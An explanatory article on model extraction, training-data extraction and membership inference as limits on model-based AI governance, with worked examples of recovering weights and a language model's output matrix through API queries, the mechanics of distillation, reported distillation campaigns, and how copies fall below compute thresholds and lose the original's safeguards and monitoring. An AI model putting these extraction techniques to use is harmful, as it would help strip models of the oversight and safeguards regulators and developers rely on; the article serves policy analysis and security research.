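# Model extraction and membership inference attacks as limits on purely model-based AI governance

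## What is model-based governance, and what are these attacks said to show about it?

Model-based governance of artificial intelligence (AI) regulates the AI model itself. Rules apply to a model based on properties such as its size, the amount of computation used to train it or its score on a test, and inspectors check compliance by examining the model. Security researchers have found attacks that extract information from a model that its owner never meant to release. Some attacks produce a copy of the model, while others recover passages of its training data or infer whether a particular record was in that data. Some writers on AI policy cite these attacks as evidence that rules built only on the model are not enough and that governments should also regulate training data.

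### What a model is, and who can see inside it

Current AI models consist mostly of weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that determine what output a model gives for each input. Developers set the weights by training rather than by hand. A program repeatedly runs the model on a large body of data, measures its error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. For a language model, the data is text, and the error is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. After training, the model can run without the data, so someone can have a complete model without a copy of the data used to train it.

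Companies that sell access to a model often keep its weights on their own machines and let customers query it through an API (application programming interface). Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, pointed out that anyone who pays can query the model, even though its owner may want both the model and its training data to stay secret.

A customer who sees only the model's answers has black-box access. White-box access means seeing the weights and the internal values the model computes on its way to an answer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which is about auditors rather than attackers, adds two categories. One is a grey zone between black-box and white-box access, which would include an API that returns the model's probabilities along with its answers. The other is "outside-the-box"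 access, which covers documentation, source code and the training data. Under this scheme, an auditor with full white-box access still cannot evaluate the training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access, but typically not the training data. Papers on attacks often call access "black-box" even when the attacker sees probabilities.

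### Rules that attach to the model

Testing a model's capabilities before release is a clear example of model-based governance. The developer or an outside evaluator gives the finished model tasks meant to show whether it could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The results influence whether the developer releases the model and with what safeguards.

The other standard example is the compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Laws measure this computation in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations in order "to capture the most advanced models", according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). A model above the threshold is presumed, without a test, to have "high impact capabilities",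 which evaluators can also establish with benchmarks, according to the text of the law on the Commission's *Article 51* page.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. So did SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) collects estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.2 × 10^25 operations to train and Google's Gemini 1.5 about 5 × 10^25. These estimates put both models above the European threshold and below the American one.

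Regulators like training compute for practical reasons. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model, that it is fairly easy to define and measure, and that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. But compute is a property of the model only in a loose sense, because it describes how the model was made, and an inspector cannot simply read it off the weights. Even the developer may be unsure what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include compute used to generate artificial training data, or used in training runs that failed and had to restart.

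Terms for model-based governance vary. Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast "model-based regulation" with rules on the uses of AI and rules on the companies that develop it. Gupta and colleagues call current policy "model-focused". In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, define "model-level governance" as measures that depend on a model's capability profile. They include security controls on the weights but exclude export controls on chips and legal protection for whistleblowers.

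Few actual regimes are purely model-based. Ball and Ramakrishnan distinguish what triggers a rule from what the rule then requires, and most laws that look model-based are so only in the trigger. SB 1047 picked out models by their training compute (and, after an amendment, by a training cost of at least $100 million), but it would then have regulated the developer's conduct by requiring a safety plan and reasonable care. The European law is more mixed. According to a compliance guide, *EU AI Act*, all providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models above the threshold must also evaluate their models, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. The requirement to publish a training summary is already data governance, which covers what data developers may collect, sell or train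 on and what they must disclose. Because few regimes are purely model-based, agreeing that such a regime would have gaps has little bearing on real ones. The harder question is whether the model-based parts of real regimes fail to do what they are meant to do.

Many critics argue, for reasons unrelated to attacks, that the measured properties of a model are a poor guide to what it can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding while almost certainly falling under the threshold of 10^26 training operations. Gupta and colleagues compare two image-analysis models on one benchmark, where a model with 170 million weights scored 81.7 and one with 3 billion scored 73.4. Goemans and colleagues list capability gains that arrive after training, from extra computation when the model answers, added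 software tools, or data that the developer never had. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that models may come to learn continuously, which would leave no finished model to test. An objection based on attacks differs from these because it could hold even if the tests measured capability perfectly.

### The attacks

Three attacks come up in this debate, and writers often run them together.

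| Attack | Target | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | The model's weights or behaviour | Black-box queries; probabilities or confidence scores make it easier | A second model that matches or approximates the first |
| Training-data extraction | The contents of the training data | Black-box queries; some methods also use the model's probabilities | Passages or records from the training data, often word for word |
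| Membership inference | One record that the attacker already holds | Usually queries that return probabilities or scores; some methods use the weights | A judgement on whether that record was in the training data |

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies all three as "privacy attacks", although the privacy that model extraction violates is the owner's commercial secrecy. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, distinguish the attacks by what they produce. Model extraction uses a model to produce another model, while the other two use a model to recover information about its training data. The defences differ accordingly. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the result of training, protects against membership inference and the reconstruction of training data, but NIST notes that it gives no guarantee against model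 extraction.

The two attacks on data also require the attacker to know different things at the start. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, point out that membership inference requires a candidate record and tells the attacker only whether the model trained on it. Extraction can produce text the attacker has never seen, but it usually needs an opening phrase to prompt the model and a way to confirm afterwards that the text is genuine.

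One attack can help with another. An attacker who has copied a model can inspect the copy's weights, which Wang and Luan describe as a route to recovering training data. Training data extraction may also use membership inference. The attacker has the model generate a large amount of text, then uses a membership score to pick out the passages that look memorised, meaning that the weights store them in recoverable form.

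### The claim and its two citations

The claim that these attacks count against model-based governance comes from *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, posted December 2024, revised June 2025). The paper says that regulation of advanced AI has settled on two approaches, governing computing power and evaluating models before deployment. It then gives some familiar limits of each. For instance, more efficient algorithms force compute thresholds steadily downwards, and evaluations can overlook capabilities.

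The paper then briefly discusses the trouble with "using evaluations alone". It mentions a study of data poisoning (the planting of harmful examples in training data) and says that research on model extraction and membership inference attacks serves to "highlight the limitations of purely model-based approaches to governance". It takes this as a reason to add data governance as "a complementary approach", without proposing to abandon evaluations. It does not explain how the attacks lead to the conclusion.

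For model extraction, Hausenloy and colleagues cite *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020). That paper reports recovering hundreds of passages of training text by querying GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 1.5 billion weights, but it does not report copying the model. This may only be a wording error, because Hausenloy and colleagues correctly cite the same work for data extraction elsewhere in their paper. If "model extraction" here just means extraction *from* a model, the citation is right, but the sentence is not about copying. If the phrase has its usual meaning, copying is part of the claim, and the citation provides no evidence for it. The 2016 paper by Tramèr and colleagues, which demonstrated model extraction against commercial services, would have been the natural citation.

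They cite Duan and colleagues to warn about membership inference, which is an odd choice because that study found that the attacks "barely outperform random guessing" in most settings.

Even with better citations, the argument would still have a gap, because research on these attacks is mostly about harm to model owners and to the people in the data. Tramèr and colleagues imagine a customer who copies a model to avoid paying for queries, or a spammer who copies a filter to get past it. NIST's example for membership inference is a medical study of a rare disease, where learning that someone took part reveals their diagnosis. None of these examples involves a regulator who has tested a model, so the argument has to connect the attacks to the regulator's problem. There are at least three possible connections.

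### Three ways to complete the argument

In the copying argument, a regulator tests a model, finds a dangerous capability, and lets the developer offer the model only through an API with safeguards. An outsider then sends the API many queries and trains a second model on the answers. If the second model also has the capability, the regulator's conditions apply to only one of the two models that have it.

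The argument works only if the copy is good at the dangerous task itself, not just at imitating the original's manner or its answers to easy questions. The rules must also fail to cover the copy. A compute threshold might well fail to cover it if copying a model takes far less computation than building it did. A requirement that every model pass a capability test before release would cover the copy in principle, but it would be hard to enforce because whoever made the copy may not intend to submit it.

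The leakage argument is that a model can pass every test it is given and still reveal data that nobody checked for. For example, an evaluation of whether a model can help with a cyberattack will not normally show that it recites a stranger's phone number when a user happens to enter certain words. Training-data extraction is the main evidence for this argument. Membership inference reveals less, though it may still expose sensitive information in a case like the medical study.

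The obvious reply is that extraction is itself a test. Carlini and colleagues found the leaks in GPT-2 by querying the model, and a regulator could add the same procedure to its tests. If that reply is right, leakage is a reason to improve the tests and only a weak objection to testing models. A proponent of the argument would have to show that testers miss leaks even when they look for them, or that the leaks they find can be fixed only by changing the data.

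The verification argument starts with rules about data. Suppose a law forbids training on certain medical records, and a developer says it complied. An outsider who has only the model must infer the training data from it, even with white-box access, because the weights do not include a list of sources. Membership inference is the natural tool for this. If it does little better than guessing, the outsider cannot establish from the model what the developer trained it on, and has to see the developer's records instead. This does not weaken capability tests, because a regulator can test whether a model can help build a weapon without knowing which documents it was trained on.

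The leakage argument depends on attacks succeeding, while the verification argument depends on them failing. The near-random results of Duan and colleagues therefore count against the first and support the second. Both arguments can be right, but only about different records, since a model may reproduce some passages word for word and still offer no usable sign of whether most other documents were in its training data.

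## How can a model be copied through its own answers?

An attacker can copy a model through an API by recovering its weights or imitating its behaviour. To recover the weights, the attacker calculates them from the model's answers. This can yield a near-exact replica, but so far researchers have managed it only for small networks and for a single layer of large ones. The attacker can instead collect many answers and train another model to give similar ones. This works on models of any size, although the copy may fall well short of the original.

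*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a copy's fidelity, or how well it agrees with the original, from its accuracy, or how well it gets the right answers. These goals conflict whenever the original makes mistakes, because a faithful copy has to repeat them. The copying argument depends only on accuracy at the dangerous task, so it makes no difference to a regulator whether the copy also repeats the original's errors on unrelated tasks.

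### Solving for the weights

For simple models, Tramèr and colleagues found that each answer is an equation in the model's weights. The easiest case is logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no predictions. With two inputs, x1 and x2, the model computes a total

t = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b

and converts it into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). An attacker who sees p can undo the conversion, because t = ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the attacker sends three queries:

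| Query (x1, x2) | Answer p | Total t | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | b = 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.953 | 3 | w1 + b = 3 |
| (0, 1) | 0.500 | 0 | w2 + b = 0 |

The first row gives b. Subtracting b from the other two totals gives w1 = 2 and w2 = −1, and the attacker now has the whole model. The totals are slightly rounded. With answers to three decimal places, w1 comes out at about 2.01, and more decimal places would shrink the error. The commercial services of the time returned high-precision confidence values, which let attackers copy models more accurately.

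A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough. The number does not depend on how much data the owner used for training. On the yes-or-no data sets that Tramèr and colleagues tried, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's platform. They also trained models of their own on two commercial services, Amazon and BigML, and attacked them as an outsider would. The four attacks took between 650 and 4,013 queries, and every copy matched its original on all the inputs tested. (The BigML models were decision trees, which give no neat equations. There the attack varied one input at a time to find where the answer changed.)

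Returning only the predicted label, "yes" or "no", without a probability makes a model harder to copy but doesn't prevent it. Tramèr and colleagues still built copies that agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs, though they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

They also copied a small neural network with 2,225 weights. Its equations have no direct solution, so they searched for weights that fitted the answers, much as one trains a model. After 11,125 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of the test records. In another experiment, they copied a face-recognition model and used the copy to reconstruct the faces of the 40 people in the original's training data. This took about a twentieth of the queries needed to attack the original directly.

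### Networks with many layers

Nobody can recover the exact weights of a typical neural network from its answers, because different weights can give identical answers. Jagielski and colleagues point out that doubling all the weights going into a neuron and halving those coming out changes nothing that a customer sees. The realistic goal is a network that gives the same answer as the original to every input. Jagielski and colleagues built the first practical attack to achieve this from answers alone, on two-layer networks.

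Some networks provably resist any such attack. A network only 12 neurons wide can output zero on all but about one in four billion inputs, if each number in the input can take 256 values, like a pixel in an ordinary image. An attacker who never tries one of these exceptions cannot learn what the network does there. Every efficient attack therefore depends on its target not being built this way.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, extended extraction to deeper networks. They compared a network's weights to a cipher's secret key and borrowed a method that cryptographers use against ciphers. It relies on the ReLU, a common type of neuron that outputs zero when its total input is negative and passes a positive total through unchanged. If an attacker slowly varies one input, the network's output moves along straight lines, with a kink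 wherever a neuron switches on or off. The change of slope at the kink is proportional to the weight between that input and that neuron. Measuring the change for every input gives the neuron's weights relative to one another. The attacker still has to work out their overall sign, because the kink alone does not show on which side the neuron is active. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its effect and repeat the procedure on the next.

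This attack recovered a digit-recognition network with 100,000 weights, using about 3 million queries and less than an hour of computing. The copy's answers differed from the original's by at most about 0.00000003. But the conditions favored the attacker, who knew the network's design, could send any numbers as input, and received raw outputs computed to 64-bit precision.

Progress since then has been slower than some headline figures suggest. Canales-Martínez and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, reported an efficient attack on an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million weights. According to Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, that experiment covered only the signs of the weights and assumed that the attacker had already found their sizes by the 2020 method, which failed beyond the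 third layer. Liu and colleagues found that the method failed because the attacker's measurements deep in the network often do not supply enough independent equations, and because kinks from later layers can be mistaken for kinks in the layer under attack. After fixing both problems, they recovered nearly all the weights of eight-layer networks, though each layer had only eight neurons. Their copies came very close to the original on 73% of the input space.

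In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) copied trained image classifiers from their output labels alone. The classifiers had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of test inputs. Those inputs were random noise, so the figure does not directly measure agreement on real images.

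Language models use the transformer design, a stack of similar blocks in which a mechanism called attention combines information from different positions in the text. In 2024, Carlini and other researchers listed five reasons why the existing attacks did not scale to commercial language models. These models accept only text as input, use neurons other than ReLUs, contain attention and other components the attacks could not handle, are far larger, and return answers of limited precision.

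Work from 2026 has started to remove some of these obstacles in the laboratory. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (*Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, 2026) studied how to recover attention weights, in what they call a "somewhat simplified setting" without immediate implications. In December, Zheng, Chen and Dong (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, 2026) recovered a complete transformer block with just over a million weights, including attention and a modern type of neuron. The method worked even when the block ran in the low-precision arithmetic common in AI, with an output error of less than 1%. All 72 test runs succeeded.

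The largest block took only about one query for every four weights, but each answer was a list of 256 numbers, so the attacker collected about 65 numbers per weight. The block also had random weights rather than trained ones, and the attacker could feed it arbitrary lists of numbers and read its output directly. A customer of a commercial model can do neither, because other blocks come before and after each one. Of the five obstacles, the restriction to text input and the size of the models remain, and nothing published so far comes close to overcoming both.

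### The last layer of a commercial language model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) avoided most of these problems by starting their attack at the final layer, where the calculation is simple.

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each prompt, the earlier layers compute a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The last layer multiplies it by a matrix of weights, the output matrix, to give one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary:

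logits = output matrix × hidden vector

A further step turns the logits into probabilities. The vocabulary usually has tens of thousands of tokens, while the hidden vector has only a few thousand numbers. The length of the hidden vector, called the model's hidden size, limits how much the logits can vary.

Take a toy model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden size of 2. Let the rows of its output matrix be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 1). Three prompts might then give these results:

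| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Logits for the five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0, 1 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5, −2 |
| C | (5, 0) | 5, 0, 5, 10, −5 |

The attacker sees only the right-hand column. Lists of five numbers could vary in five independent ways, but C equals twice B minus A. Any further prompt would also give a combination of A and B. The number of independent lists, called the rank, is therefore 2, which is the hidden size.

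For a real model, the attacker sends more prompts than the largest plausible hidden size and calculates the rank of the stacked answers. Because of rounding errors, no list is an exact combination of the others, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the point where the remaining variation suddenly drops to almost nothing. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the drop came almost exactly at its hidden size of 2,048.

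The same answers also partly reveal the output matrix. In the toy example, an attacker could write the logits for A and B side by side and use them as the matrix. With hidden vectors of (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (−1, 2) for C, this substitute reproduces every answer in the table. It equals the true matrix multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix, and the attacker cannot tell from the answers which version the model uses.

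No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the logits. Some returned probabilities for the few most likely tokens, and let customers raise or lower the score of chosen tokens (a "logit bias", useful for example to keep a model from using certain words). By raising different tokens in turn, the researchers could bring each one into view and piece together the full list. With OpenAI's permission, they tried the attack on five of its models:

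| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct. To protect the weights, the researchers did not carry out the full recovery on the three models with estimated costs. OpenAI also asked them not to publish the sizes of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They spent less than $1,000 on queries and estimated the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096.

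These were the first weights precisely recovered from a deployed transformer model, but they were a small part of it. In LLaMA 7B, an open model with a hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, the output matrix holds about 131 million of roughly 7 billion weights, or less than 2%. The attack recovers none of the layers that compute the hidden vector, which do nearly all of the model's computation, so the stolen matrix cannot answer questions by itself. Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for going beyond one layer and no immediate practical consequences of learning that layer. The best-known theft of weights from a commercial language model therefore provides almost no support for the copying argument, since nobody gained a dangerous capability from it.

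OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs before the paper appeared, to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper does not specify those changes, but it suggests several possible defenses. A provider could remove the logit bias, replace it with a list of forbidden tokens, or refuse any query that combines the bias with a request for probabilities. Hiding probabilities but keeping the bias would not stop the attack, because an attacker could still infer the logits by observing which token ranks highest, at roughly ten times the cost. Providers could also add random noise to the scores or limit the number of biased queries per prompt. Each option would make the API less useful to legitimate customers, including outside testers who use the scores to study a model.

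### Training an imitator

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes model extraction when someone trains a student on the outputs of another company's model without permission.

The copier assembles prompts that cover the skills to be copied, sends them to the teacher, and saves the answers. The student has usually already learned language from a large body of text. Training then works as it does for any language model, except that the error is the gap between the student's next-token probabilities and the teacher's output.

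How the copier can measure this gap depends on what the teacher's API reveals. Write q(k) for the teacher's probability of token k, and p(k) for the student's. If the copier can see all the teacher's probabilities, the quantity to minimise at each position is

loss = −Σ q(k) · ln p(k),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the copier has only the text, the loss uses just the token y that the teacher actually wrote:

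loss = −ln p(y).

In both cases, training averages the loss over every position in every answer.

Suppose that at some position the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With full probabilities, the loss is 0.89, and training pushes the student towards the teacher's probabilities. With text alone, if the teacher wrote the first token, the loss is 0.69, and training pushes the student to make that token more likely. Over many answers, though, the teacher will write the first token about 70% of the time, the second 20% and the third 10%, so the average text-only loss is the same as the loss with full probabilities. Hiding probabilities therefore forces the copier to collect more answers, but the student can still learn the same thing. This is why API limits that stop the theft of an output matrix offer much less protection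 against distillation.

RAND's short guide *Model Extraction* rates copying of this kind as "low-moderate" in difficulty when the provider has no safeguards such as query limits. In its scenario, an attacker collects thousands of questions and answers and uses them to train a copycat at a fraction of the original's cost. The rating is reasonable for making some copy, but it doesn't indicate how good the copy will be.

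### How much ability comes across?

Early results were discouraging for copiers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) studied open models, such as Meta's LLaMA, that had been trained to imitate ChatGPT. The imitators picked up ChatGPT's style and became better at following instructions, but they fell short on factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Paid human raters had trouble noticing these shortfalls, so the imitators could look much better than they were. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company with a powerful base model (a model after its initial training on a large body of text) had an advantage that imitation would not easily erase. They added that a competitor with an equally good base model could easily mimic the behaviour of the company's model.

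This finding applied to the models and data of 2023, and it no longer holds as a general rule. That changed with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Training a student model on these traces exposes it to the intermediate steps, including how the teacher model checks its work and corrects mistakes.

*DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its reasoning model R1, describes a large test of this kind of copying. DeepSeek trained several smaller open models on about 800,000 samples that it had prepared with R1. One with 32 billion weights then solved 72.6% of the problems on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. A base model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, instead of on these samples, reached only 47.0%.

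DeepSeek was copying its own model, and it could discard samples with wrong answers. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, were closer to an outsider's position. They collected reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models for about 59,000 questions, then selected just 1,000 for training. Their student, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights, improved from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024 after this training, and scored 56.7% when they made it reason for longer before answering. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

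A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics, so the student probably already had most of the necessary knowledge from its initial training and learned from the traces how to use it in long, careful chains of reasoning. If so, the results of 2023 and 2025 are largely consistent. The quality of the student's base model still matters a great deal, as Gudibande and colleagues said, but by 2025 anyone could download a strong one.

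This is much stronger evidence for the copying argument than the theft of an output layer, because it shows that copying can transfer real ability at a hard task. It does not prove that every dangerous ability would transfer. Competition mathematics has short answers that anyone can check, so a copier can easily find good questions and measure progress. Practical advice on laboratory work is harder to verify, and a student model could learn to sound like an expert without gaining the expertise, as the imitators of 2023 did.

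### What a copy lacks

A student model has none of the teacher's weights and often has a different size and design. It learns only from the teacher's answers to the copier's questions. A skill that those questions didn't cover will improve only if training on other material happens to help it, and a behaviour that appears only on very rare inputs will probably not be copied. This is a milder version of the problem that Jagielski and colleagues identified with networks that output zero on almost every input.

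Facts also transfer less readily than methods. A reasoning trace can show how to approach a whole class of problems, but an obscure fact helps only with questions about that fact. A copier who wants the teacher's breadth of knowledge has to query the teacher on many topics or rely on what the student already knows. Even with 800,000 training samples, DeepSeek's student scored 62.1% on graduate-level science questions, compared with its teacher's 71.5%.

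The copy also does not receive the original model's later updates, and it runs without the provider's filters and monitoring.

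## Do rules that apply to a tested model reach its copies?

In 2026, American AI companies and US government agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale without permission. The accused companies never accepted the conditions that apply to the originals, and some publish their models' weights for anyone to download. If the accusations are right, the copying argument applies to something that has already happened.

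### What the accusers have reported

The first detailed account came from Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It based the attribution on network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases on reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and saw it redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

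These grounds are plausible, but Anthropic described its evidence without publishing it, so outsiders have to take the attribution on trust. None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

Anthropic made another accusation in June, against operators linked to Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the American think tank SCSP, collects the figures and cautions that nobody has independently verified them.

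| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, long tasks, acting as an agent |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use as an agent |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |

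According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used some of this traffic to have Claude grade answers against a rubric. A student model can learn from such grades by trial and error, without copying the teacher's text.

In September, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names the four companies above along with StepFun and Z.AI, and alleges that they have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

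The agencies also listed American models that they said the companies had copied, and at least one list cannot be right as written. According to that list, DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek could have used the two American models for later versions, so the mistake does not refute the accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the details.

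China's foreign ministry urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and credited the country's progress to its own technological strength, according to the Associated Press (*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, ABC News, 2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the AP's questions.

On 30 September, OpenAI described a campaign aimed at the model reasoning that it normally hides from users. By the company's account in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), it first noticed low-level activity on 1 July, saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and stopped the operation on 28 July, by which time there were 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but gave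 no technical evidence and told Johnson that it would share nothing more "for security reasons". Johnson asked Moonshot for comment and reported no answer.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a copier gained. Muennighoff and colleagues nearly doubled their student model's mathematics score with only 1,000 reasoning traces, so 16,000 prompts could matter even though they are far fewer than Anthropic's millions.

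### How much do these companies owe to distillation?

The NSA, CISA and the FBI made the strongest claim, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Anthropic wrote more cautiously that the laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, concluded that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer called the influence of distillation "plausibly significant" and listed it alongside smuggled chips, espionage and other American sources of Chinese capability.

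In *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence for these claims, and that some pointed to the model's own technical innovations. In *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, Hsiao (2026) noted that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models, so the borrowing goes both ways.

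None of these is a numerical estimate. The closest is a comparison in the SCSP report, based on an index of more than 50 benchmarks. The gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, then widened to 9 by November 2025. A later comparison put Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. SCSP warned that convergence does not establish causation. The timing does not fit a simple causal explanation either, because most of the gap closed before the large campaigns that Anthropic has reported.

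To find out how much the American outputs help, a developer would have to train the same model with and without them and compare the results. In DeepSeek's test on its own small models, distillation easily beat trial and error, which suggests that the effect can be large when a weak student learns from a much stronger teacher. A developer whose model is already close to the teacher's level probably gains less.

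The heated dispute over distillation matters less to a regulator than it may seem. Conditions on Claude would not bind Kimi K3, whether or not Moonshot used Claude to build it. Distillation changes how soon a rival gains the same ability and how much it pays.

### A copy below the compute threshold

A compute threshold can miss a copy by a wide margin. A common rule of thumb puts the training computation of a language model at

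operations = 6 × weights × training tokens.

Training a model takes about six operations per weight for each token, about two to compute the output and four to work out how to adjust the weight. A developer might train a student model with 30 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text, then on a billion tokens generated by a teacher model with, say, a trillion weights. The teacher uses only about two operations per weight for each token because it is not being trained.

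| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of the student | 6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Training on the teacher's text | 6 × 30 billion × 1 billion | 1.8 × 10^20 |
| Writing the teacher's text | 2 × 1 trillion × 1 billion | 2 × 10^21 |

The total is about 18% of the European threshold of 10^25 operations, and distillation adds only one ten-thousandth to the compute used for the student's initial training. Even counting the compute used to generate the teacher's text, the developer could train the student on about 3.8 trillion tokens of that text before the total exceeded the threshold.

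Real models fall in this range. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1, gives 14.8 trillion training tokens and 37 billion weights used for each token, out of a much larger total. By the same formula, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold.

Changing what counts as training computation helps very little. A recital in the European AI Act already includes the computation used to generate synthetic data, but the table shows that this adds little to the total. A law could instead add the teacher's training computation to the student's total. That would put any student of a very large model over the threshold, including a great many harmless models, because developers routinely train small models on the output of large ones.

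Someone who starts from a model that another company has already trained is even further from being covered by the rules. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training computation. In the example, one third would be 6 × 10^23 operations, over 3,000 times what the distillation needs.

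This arithmetic shows only that the threshold would not flag the student model, which is a failure only if the student is dangerous. Even then, European law lets the Commission designate a smaller model as having equivalent capabilities, but officials must first know about the model and have some evidence of what it can do.

### Do the original's safeguards carry over?

Developers protect a model partly with filters and monitoring around it, which a copier never receives, and partly by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. A copy could in principle learn to refuse them too. Anthropic said in February, without reporting a test, that illicit copies are "unlikely to retain those safeguards". Experiments elsewhere mostly support this claim.

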